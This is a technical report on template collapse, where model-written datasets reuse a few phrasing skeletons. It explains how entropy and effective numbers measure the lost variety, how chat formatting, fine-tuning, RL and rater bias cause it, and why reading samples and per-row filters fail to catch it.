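# Template collapse in language-model outputs: how repeated phrasing lowers entropy and goes unnoticed in synthetic data and distillation

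## What template collapse is and how it lowers entropy

Template collapse happens when a large set of model-written texts relies on a few recurring templates of wording, structure or reasoning. It matters most to people who use language models to write training data. A model asked for thousands of stories, exam questions or worked solutions often returns the same few constructions with new names and numbers. Each text can be correct and fluent, so someone who reads them one at a time may never notice the repetition.

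Suppose a model has to write opening lines for short stories, and the resulting dataset contains these rows:

- Amara arrived in Lisbon with one suitcase and a letter that nobody else had read.
- Tomás arrived in Osaka with one suitcase and a letter that nobody else had read.
- Ingrid arrived in Quito with one suitcase and a letter that nobody else had read.
- Yusuf arrived in Halifax with one suitcase and a letter that nobody else had read.

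Any one of these sentences would be fine alone, but together they are one sentence with two blanks. The fixed part is the template, or skeleton, and the names and places are its details. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) formally defines a template as an abstracted sequence that recurs at least a chosen number of times. A function produces these sequences by abstracting away from the exact tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). In that paper, the function replaces each word with its part of speech, but for the rows above, blanking out the proper names is enough. The choice of function determines what counts as a detail. A script that blanked out the people but not the cities would report four skeletons here instead of one.

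Real datasets can contain a lot of repeated phrasing. TinyStories is a collection of model-written children's stories for training very small models. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara et al., 2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of those stories. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026), several small models rewrote web pages as math problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, which the paper calls "template collapse".

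A shared opening is weak evidence by itself, since a human textbook might label every exercise the same way. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labeled the phrases in replies to people seeking emotional support by tactic, using ten tactics such as paraphrasing, validating and advising. One flexible sequence of tactics fits 83–90% of the model replies, and 60–83% in a held-out sample. Raters still found the model replies more empathic than the human ones. Some of the template is probably common to comforting people in general, because the short opening part of the sequence also fits 61% of the human replies in the first study, compared with 88–92% of the model replies.

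### Sampling, synthetic data and distillation

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025, *LLM Probability Concentration*). A fixed prompt therefore defines a distribution over whole texts, and each request draws from it independently. The suitcase skeleton, if it has probability 0.7 on the first request, still has that probability on the thousandth.

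*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes requesting exam questions from a model five at a time and clearing the conversation after each batch. The first 30 batches contain distinct questions on diverse topics, but later output converges on a narrow range. This can happen without any change in the model, because independent draws from a narrow distribution look varied until the common outputs have all appeared once.

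Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. Niklaus and colleagues call it a standard component of language-model training, and one project they cite rephrased two trillion tokens of web text. In distillation, a related method, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, either by training on the teacher's texts or by matching the teacher's probabilities token by token. Either way, the student learns how often the teacher uses each phrasing, along with the teacher's facts. A student that perfectly fits a dataset with the suitcase skeleton in 70% of its rows will write that skeleton 70% of the time. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that students amplify the lack of diversity they inherit from a teacher.

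How much this harms the student is harder to determine. Niklaus and colleagues trained students on data from six model families. SmolLM2's data had 1,897 distinct openings, compared with 40 in Qwen 3's. It also had more mistakes (57% of its equations were right, compared with 79% of Qwen 3's), but its students averaged 16.55 across benchmarks, compared with 14.49 for Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the higher score to the data's diversity. Variety of openings can't be the whole explanation, though, because Falcon 3, with only 476 openings, produced the second-best students, while Gemma 3, with 1,857, produced the second-worst.

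### Entropy and effective number

Measuring how much variety a dataset has lost requires a number for variety. For example, a set of 1,000 story openings might contain 700 that use the suitcase skeleton, 200 that introduce somebody who has run the only bookshop in some town for thirty years, and 100 in which a stranger asks for the keys to some town's lighthouse.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution. Meeting a skeleton whose share of the rows is $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise: none if every row has that skeleton, one bit if half of them do. Entropy is the average surprise, with each skeleton weighted by its share:

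$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

| Skeleton | Rows | Share $p$ | Surprise (bits) | Share × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 700 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Bookshop | 200 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| Lighthouse | 100 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 1.16 |

The skeleton entropy is 1.16 bits, or 0.80 nats with natural logarithms. If all 1,000 rows had different skeletons, each skeleton's share would be 1/1,000 and the entropy would be $\log_2 1000 = 9.97$ bits, the maximum for 1,000 rows.

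Entropy is easier to interpret when converted from bits to an effective number, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy. Here it is $2^{1.16} \approx 2.2$. The dataset has three skeletons, but one dominates, so there is only slightly more variety than in an even split between two. The fully varied dataset has an effective number of 1,000. The effective number can be much smaller than the raw count. Qwen 3's outputs had 40 distinct openings, but 76% of the rows used one of them, so the effective number is at most about 4, even if the remaining rows spread evenly over the other 39.

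*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a good reason to report changes in diversity as effective numbers rather than entropy. If a plague wipes out 90% of a continent's million equally common species, entropy falls by only 17%, while the effective number falls by 90%, matching the share of species lost. Likewise, cutting 1,000 equally common skeletons in a text to 100 lowers entropy by only a third, even though 90% of the skeletons are gone.

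Neither measure accounts for how similar the kinds are. A forest of ten larch species gets the same score as a forest of ten very different tree species, and two skeletons that differ only in having "one suitcase" or "a single suitcase" count as entirely different kinds.

### Why the loss is easy to overlook

The entropy of a text splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{skeleton}) + H(\text{details} \mid \text{skeleton})$$

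The second term is the uncertainty about the details once the skeleton is known, averaged over skeletons. This decomposition is the chain rule for entropy, which *Entropy and Diversity* illustrates with written French. A symbol such as "à" can be sent as a letter followed by an accent, so the average number of bits per symbol is the average for the letter plus the average for the accent given that letter. The skeleton corresponds to the letter and the details to the accent.

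Suppose each row in the example also draws one of 1,000 names and one of 1,000 places, all equally likely. Each draw adds 9.97 bits, so the two add 19.9 bits and bring the total to 21.1, of which the skeleton supplies about 5%. If every row used the suitcase skeleton, total entropy would fall by only that 5%, even though the dataset would have no structural variety left.

Looking for duplicates doesn't help either. Two rows are identical only if they share a skeleton (probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54), a name and a place, so the chance that any given pair matches is 0.54 in a million. 1,000 rows form 499,500 pairs, so the expected number of identical pairs is about 0.27. Most such datasets therefore contain no exact duplicates for a deduplication step to remove.

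Counting whole rows also misses the collapse. The 21.1 bits describe the process that generates the rows, but the entropy calculated from a tally of 1,000 rows cannot exceed 9.97 bits. If every row is unique, the result is 9.97 bits, the same as for a dataset with 1,000 different skeletons. The collapse becomes visible only after someone removes the details and counts the skeletons that remain.

### Three levels at which variety can disappear

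The narrowest level is the next token. Yang and colleagues measure it with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens averaged over the length of a text. They found that alignment tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) cuts the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The cut can be larger at the start of an output, where much of the skeleton is chosen. In one case the branching factor there fell from 12 to 1.2. But averaging over tokens can make a large loss of skeletons look small. If each story opening is 20 tokens long, 21.1 bits per row gives a branching factor of 2.1. A source with 1,000 equally likely skeletons and the same names and places would have 450 times as many effective skeletons, but its branching factor would be 2.8, only about a third higher.

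The next level up is variety among responses to a single prompt. Low variety here is sometimes right, as when the prompt asks for the capital of France. It also need not ruin a dataset, since someone who varies the prompts enough can build a varied dataset from a model that answers each prompt nearly the same way every time.

Varied prompts don't guarantee varied replies, though. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, every post described a different person's trouble, but the replies followed the same sequence. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) reserve the name "template collapse" for a related failure in models trained by reinforcement learning: the reasoning varies between attempts at the same prompt but hardly depends on which prompt the model is answering (prompt and reasoning have low mutual information). This report uses the term in its broader sense.

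The widest level is the whole dataset. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects, using about 70,000 different prompts. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral family opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush." When each word is counted once per poem, the most common 1% of content words made up 46–62% of word occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, which probably exaggerates the gap, because a larger corpus contains more rare words and the top 1% of its vocabulary therefore includes more words.

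The models could use many other words but mostly repeated the same ones. Even the model with the smallest range used 3,794 different words in rhymes.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is the general case: a model's outputs resemble one another more than samples from the population they are meant to represent. The definition needs a reference population, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make it exact with a collision ratio. They take the probability that two responses to the same prompt coincide and divide it by the same probability for the reference population. Suppose all the story openings came from one prompt. Two of them share a skeleton with probability 0.54. If two human writers answering that prompt did so with probability 0.27, the ratio would be 2, and the model would offer half as many effective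 choices as the humans. (This effective number is one divided by the collision probability. It gives common kinds more weight than $2^H$ does, and comes to 1.9 for the three skeletons.)

Collapse is not universal by this measure. Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on survey questions, and three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming problems the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied solutions than people did.

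Model collapse occurs when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before, and over the generations rare content disappears and then quality declines. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularized the term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as collapse, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the same results can qualify under one definition and not under another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another, and shows that a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if that text traces back only to stable sources.

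Template collapse can be complete in the first dataset a model writes, without any repeated training on model output. Training on that dataset may then be the first step toward model collapse. The term "silent collapse" would suit much of the above, but it already has a narrower meaning. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, uses it for repeated training in which a model's entropy shrinks while its validation scores hold steady or improve.

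## Where the repeated templates come from

A repeated template can come from the prompt, the formatting around the prompt, or any of several stages in the model's training, and the remedy depends on the source. New prompts will help if the dataset came from one overused prompt, but much less if the model has learned only one way to answer.

Most assistants start as a base model, which only continues text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then train it toward answers that raters prefer. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict the raters' preferences and developers train the language model to score well on it. Many developers also add a round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing an automatic check, such as having the correct final number in a math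 problem.

Repeated templates are easy to attribute to the wrong training stage. OpenAI's early instruction-following model text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply whenever it was asked whether bugs are real, often with more than 99% probability on a token. Its most likely "random" number from 0 to 100 was usually 97, 33 or 42. A forum post attributed this behavior to RLHF in its title, and its author discussed it with dozens of people for months without hearing an objection. The author changed the title and added a correction after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The observations were still right, but OpenAI had apparently trained the model on the same human feedback data by a slightly different method, so either the data or the method could have narrowed its answers.

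A safer approach is to change one thing at a time and count the skeletons before and after.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt reused | Vary the prompt's subject and wording | New prompts bring new skeletons |
| Chat formatting | Send the same instruction as plain text | Variety rises with no new instruction |
| Narrow fine-tuning data | Compare the model before and after supervised fine-tuning | Skeletons become fewer, and the survivors are common in the training examples |
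| Raters' taste for the familiar | Give raters, or the reward model, pairs of equally good answers | They pick the more familiar one |
| Reinforcement learning | Compare the model before and after this stage | The commonest skeleton's share grows |

The last three tests usually require preference data or checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages of training), and companies rarely release either for their strongest models.

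### The prompt and its formatting

Seemingly irrelevant details can affect how much a model's responses to a repeated prompt vary. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times. With the usual chat formatting (the markers that software puts around a message to show whose turn it is), the headlines were overwhelmingly about science. Without the markers, the same instruction produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other topics. Both runs repeated the same instruction, so repetition alone can't explain the narrow result.

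Yun and colleagues then compared the two formats on five models and nine tasks. Plain text gave more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B recommended books, removing the markers raised the entropy of the titles from 1.49 to 4.03. The effective number of titles therefore rose almost sixfold if those figures are in bits, or more than twelvefold if they are in nats.

Variety increased only a little when the special chat markers were replaced with meaningless ones, when plain-text labels for "user" and "assistant" were used, or when the format switched randomly between several chat formats. Next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens was lower with chat formatting than without it. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, added less variety with the markers than without them.

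The markers probably work as a cue for behavior that the model learned in fine-tuning. To test this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with and without chat formatting. They scored variety by the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt:

| Fine-tuning | Prompt | Short stories (ROCStory) | Factual questions (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chat formatting | Chat formatting | 0.365 | 0.499 |
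| With chat formatting | Plain text | 0.474 | 0.667 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 0.398 | 0.716 |

On factual questions, the model trained and prompted without chat formatting gave the most varied answers. Its stories were only slightly more varied than those from the fully chat-formatted setup, so most of the gain in story variety seems to come from prompting a model in a format it wasn't trained on.

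That mismatch lowered accuracy, with the chat-trained model solving 39% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems with its usual formatting but 24% without it. The model trained and run on plain text solved 44%. Anyone who strips the formatting from an existing model to get more varied data should therefore recheck its answers.

### When the training target is itself narrow

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

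$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the one that training started from. KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Exactly one distribution maximizes this objective:

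$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Each output's new probability is its original probability times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in a course on RLHF, calls the resulting distribution a "reward-tilted reference".

Suppose the reference model writes the suitcase, bookshop and lighthouse openings 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a reward model gives suitcase openings 1.0 and the others 0.9. The optimum then depends heavily on $\beta$:

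| $\beta$ | Boost to suitcase, $e^{0.1/\beta}$ | Suitcase | Bookshop | Lighthouse | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 72% | 19% | 9% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 86% | 9% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.998% | 0.001% | 0.0006% | 1.0 |

A small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability when the penalty is weak. This is the central argument of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their example of a weak penalty is $\beta = 0.001$, ten times weaker than in the last row. On this account, collapse isn't a failure of the training algorithm, since an algorithm that worked perfectly would reach the same narrow distribution. (Real training runs may stop well short of it.)

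*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model could write keeps a nonzero probability. Those probabilities do stay above zero, but they can be too small to keep a dataset varied. In the last row, only about one opening in 51,000 lacks the suitcase, so there is a 98% chance that all the openings in a set of 1,000 will include it.

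*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, an effect the penalty only reduces. The example is consistent with this, since a larger $\beta$ moves the shares closer to the reference model's. But the penalty can't move them past the reference split of 70/20/10, so it won't add variety that the reference model lacked.

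Equal rewards don't add variety either. An automatic check typically gives every correct answer the same reward, so the exponential factors cancel. If all three openings pass, their shares stay at 70/20/10 for any $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes. A bonus of $\beta \ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25\beta$ for the bookshop opening and $\beta \ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95\beta$ for the lighthouse opening would give each of the three openings a third of the probability. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this kind of adjustment increased diversity without lowering quality.

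### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters systematically favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They explain it using established findings in cognitive psychology, confirm it in preference datasets, and propose a prompting method to get around it. Skobelev and colleagues, citing that work, note that raters favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

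Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus a familiarity bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The optimal policy then gives answers of equal quality probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha = \beta$, each skeleton's share is squared and rescaled, so a 70/20/10 split becomes 91/7/2. The effective number of skeletons falls from 2.2 to 1.4, even though the suitcase opening is no better than the others.

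Collecting more ratings won't remove the raters' bias, because even a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce it. Raters who see answers one at a time also can't mark down a repeated opening, because they don't see how many other answers in the dataset use it.

A badly chosen reward can have much stranger effects. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalled a model that the company had accidentally over-trained to produce positive sentiment. It ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given to continue.

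Typicality bias can't explain every collapse, though. In the most detailed study of the training stages, one line of models lost most of its variety before preference training began.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released both the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including math, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings, excluding any reasoning before the final answer.

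The checkpoints come from the base model and three lines of training. Think models reason step by step before answering, and their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from only two teachers. Instruct models answer directly, and their fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

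The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed between 45% of Think's variety, on IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions), and 80%, on one-sentence news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues suspect this was because its two teachers gave similar answers. DPO then removed only about a tenth of Think's remaining variety, compared with more than a third of Instruct's. They attribute Think's smaller drop to its better and worse answers already being alike, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

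Think and Instruct are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because Instruct was fine-tuned from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the result of a partial recovery, and doesn't show how much diversity a base model would lose if it were fine-tuned directly on Instruct's broader data. This fits the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity.

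Instruct's data had more sources, but it also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, so the study can't establish which feature of the data caused the recovery. Isolating the effect of the number of teachers would require starting from one checkpoint and varying only that number. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data to future work, though they already advise against relying on one or two teachers when variety matters.

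RL-Zero's 93% may be high because training hardly changed most of these models, which would make it easy for them to keep their variety. They barely improved on the base model. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Olmo's developers used no KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the formula above doesn't describe this stage. The stage had a small average effect on diversity, but on GSM8K it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to a reward that concentrated probability on the dominant correct method.

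#### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues report that making the Think models answer without step-by-step reasoning never restored diversity. They did this by inserting an empty reasoning section, and they conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights rather than in the step-by-step reasoning.

Their scores support this on most tasks but not on summarization. For the final Think model, average diversity on the 12 other tasks was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On the three summarization tasks, it doubled without reasoning, from 0.115 to 0.237, compared with 0.361 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. On one set of news articles, judges preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 98% of the time with reasoning but only 50% without it, so some of the added diversity may come from worse summaries.

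Accuracy also fell on other tasks, including a drop of 18 percentage points on GSM8K. For most tasks, turning off reasoning makes answers worse without making them more varied. The test didn't remove the chat formatting, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse depends on the markers that Yun and colleagues studied.

#### More varied words, less varied meaning

Post-training often made the wording more varied while the answers became more alike in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured lexical diversity by counting distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. On WritingPrompts, a story-writing task, the lexical score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the semantic score (embedding distance) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the effective number of distinct meanings among 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

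Lexical diversity rose on 10 of the 15 tasks for the final Think model and fell on the other five, including GSM8K and two coding benchmarks. Some of the rise may not reflect more variety between answers, because base models tend to repeat themselves within a long text, which also lowers their count of distinct sequences. Someone who checked only the wording of the stories would still have concluded that training had made them more varied.

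### Losing wrong answers and losing alternatives

Some of the lost variety is harmless. If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different mistakes, removing the mistakes makes the set less diverse but more useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. A drop that persists among the correct answers is narrowing, and the rest comes from removing mistakes.

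They report that genuine narrowing accounts for 83.4% of the drop on IFEval, 38% on MBPP (a set of short Python problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval (another coding test). The first two figures are hard to reproduce. Using the paper's scores for the final Think and Instruct models to divide the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers gives 91–95% for IFEval and 62–65% for MBPP. By this calculation, the genuine share is still larger on IFEval than on MBPP, but it is more than half on both.

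Genuine narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful. The base model's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 56% to 80% when its final answer is the most common of 16 samples. Think's accuracy rises only from 93.0% to 93.4%, partly because it has few errors left to fix and partly because its 16 answers are nearly the same.

A lower diversity score therefore isn't enough reason to reject a model as a source of synthetic data. When coding solutions become less varied, the lost variety may have been mostly bugs. Stories have no wrong answers of this kind to lose, but both Think and Instruct still fell from 6.9 effective meanings per prompt to 2.6 on them, while judges preferred their stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

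### Why different models give similar answers

Switching to another model may not help, because models from different developers often converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real questions with no single right answer and used them to compare models. Individual models repeated themselves, and the similarity between different models was even more pronounced. In one example, according to a blog post by ClawSouls, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, describing time as either a river or a weaver.

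*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares model outputs with human writing that was probably in the models' training data. Models reviewed 742 books that had ten Goodreads reviews each. For most books, more than 85% of Llama-2-chat's reviews were positive, while the share of positive human reviews ranged from 0% to 100% across books. On easy programming problems, GPT-4's correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than correct human solutions did. Wu and colleagues suspect that alignment training causes this narrowing. That would also explain why the narrowing can be useful, since the models' code was more often correct and efficient.

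Possible shared causes of similar answers from different companies' models include overlapping pretraining text (which already contains some of the templates) and raters with similar tastes. One company's prompt or reward model can't explain the similarity. The companies may also train on text that other models wrote. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that ChatGPT's output has spread so widely through the internet and other companies' datasets that even models without RLHF imitate its habits.

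If so, a model trained without raters or rewards can still pick up another model's templates from its fine-tuning examples, but its developer could count the templates in those examples before training.

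## Why reading and scoring examples misses the problem

People usually check synthetic data by reading some of it. In July 2026 appvoid, a user of the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, complained that many large synthetic datasets there looked like templates, and urged people to check batches of 100 or 1,000 rows by hand. Another user replied that reading rows one at a time finds the wrong ones but "can't catch the templated ones", even if someone reads 1,000 rows built from only three skeletons. appvoid answered that counting skeletons also misses some repetition, because the count covers only what the parser measures. A batch with many skeletons can still repeat the same reasoning, tone or difficulty.

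The second user is right about any check that gives each row its own score. Suppose a grader scores every row from 1 to 10 and the developer tracks the average. Replacing every row with a copy of the highest-scoring one would give the highest average possible from those rows.

People who read 20 rows in a sitting do compare them, though, even without meaning to. They will notice the repetition only if the collapse is severe enough.

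### What a reader of 20 rows can notice

Twenty rows form 190 pairs. If 100,000 rows use 1,000 equally common skeletons, any two rows match with probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the reader should expect 0.19 matching pairs. The chance of meeting no repeat at all is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{19}\left(1-\frac{i}{1000}\right) \approx 0.83$$

| Equally common skeletons | Expected matching pairs in 20 rows | Chance of no repeat in 20 rows | Expected matching pairs in 200 rows |
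|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 | 0% | 6,633 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 13% | 199 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 83% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 2 |

Reading can reveal severe collapse. In the example with three skeletons, the fourth row has to repeat an earlier skeleton, and someone who read 1,000 rows would see each one about 333 times. But reading fails on moderate collapse. In the dataset with 1,000 skeletons, each one appears about 100 times, yet five out of six people who read 20 rows will see no repetition.

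Reading more rows helps less than the table suggests, because the reader may not notice a repeat. With 1,000 skeletons, a sample of 77 rows has a 95% chance of containing at least one repeated skeleton. But only about three of the sample's 2,926 pairs of rows match, and to spot one, the reader has to remember the first suitcase story when the second appears 50 rows later with a different name and city.

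A small sample can also miss repetition in an uneven dataset. Suppose one skeleton fills 10% of the rows and every other row is unique. A sample of 20 rows will contain that skeleton at least twice 61% of the time. If the skeleton fills only 1% of the rows, the chance drops to 1.7%, even though 1,000 rows in a dataset of 100,000 use it.

Skilled readers also disagree about what counts as repetitive. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and short answers. One of the labels, "structure", covered repetition and templated writing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the editors' agreement on whether a text had this fault was 0.15, and their agreement on factual errors was 0.75. They looked for repetition within a single text, which should be easier to spot than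 a template shared by two texts far apart in a dataset.

### Filters that favor the common form

Many pipelines score each row and discard the low scorers. This can't detect template collapse, and it can make it worse. Suppose 60% of the rows have one form and 40% have another, and a filter passes 90% of the common form but only 50% of the rare one. Out of 100 rows, 54 common and 20 rare ones survive, which is a 73/27 split. Each further pass multiplies the ratio of common to rare by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8:

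| Passes | Common form | Rare form | Share of rows that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | |
| One | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Two | 83% | 17% | 79% |
| Three | 90% | 10% | 83% |

The pass rate rises as the data narrows, so a developer who tracks it might conclude that the data is getting better.

The table applies when each pass makes a fresh decision. Running one deterministic filter twice would remove nothing the second time. A decision is fresh when a model judge follows a reward model with similar preferences, or when a model trained on the filtered rows writes the next batch. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the second case. In each round, a model writes a large pool of candidates, a selection rule favors those with high reward, and the model retrains on the selection. If the model fits the selection exactly,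 each round shifts probability toward high-reward outputs, as in the reinforcement-learning formula above with $\beta = 1$. These shifts compound, so selecting on a single reward eventually moves almost all the probability to the highest-scoring outputs.

Falahati and colleagues prove that choosing between two rewards at random can prevent this. If the rewards favor clearly different kinds of output, both kinds survive, in proportions close to how often the pipeline applies each reward. In the example above, a developer could fill half the dataset using the original filter and half using a reversed one that passes 50% of the common form and 90% of the rare one. The 60/40 split would become 59/41 after one round and gradually approach 50/50. Under the theorem's conditions, outputs that neither reward favors still disappear.

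### Do model judges prefer familiar text?

A real filter does more damage the more strongly it favors common forms. Human raters have a documented bias toward familiar text, as the previous section described. The evidence on model judges is mixed, and most of it concerns predictability or authorship rather than repeated templates.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from Reddit with 100 stories by five recent models, without telling raters which were which. Human raters scored the AI stories significantly higher on two of 11 qualities, and their scores didn't differ significantly on the other nine. A model judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 and gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity. That judge would be useless for filtering synthetic stories by creativity, because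 it couldn't rank any of them above the others.

The judge's scores also fell as perplexity (how hard a text is for a model to predict) rose. But human scores showed a weak tendency in the same direction, and Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. They took two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the checkpoint from each training stage write stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. Training lowered the stories' surprisal per token, measured with the other family's base model, by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr. But when the models judged which story was better, training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by as much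 as one percentage point. For the pairs that differed most, the upper bound on the increase was about five points.

They also found evidence that low perplexity may reflect more than familiarity. When they tried to get less predictable stories from one Zephyr model, three of the eight stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. A judge that marks down surprising text may therefore be doing so because the text is bad, which could explain part of the correlation that Tutone and colleagues found.

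Other studies suggest that familiarity is only part of what moves judges:

- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own outputs when the comparison was limited to the texts they found most predictable. The effect was clear on coding problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no favoritism) but tiny on health questions (1.03).
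- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic cues and found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality and for how harsh each judge was, although a pure familiarity effect should have produced some.

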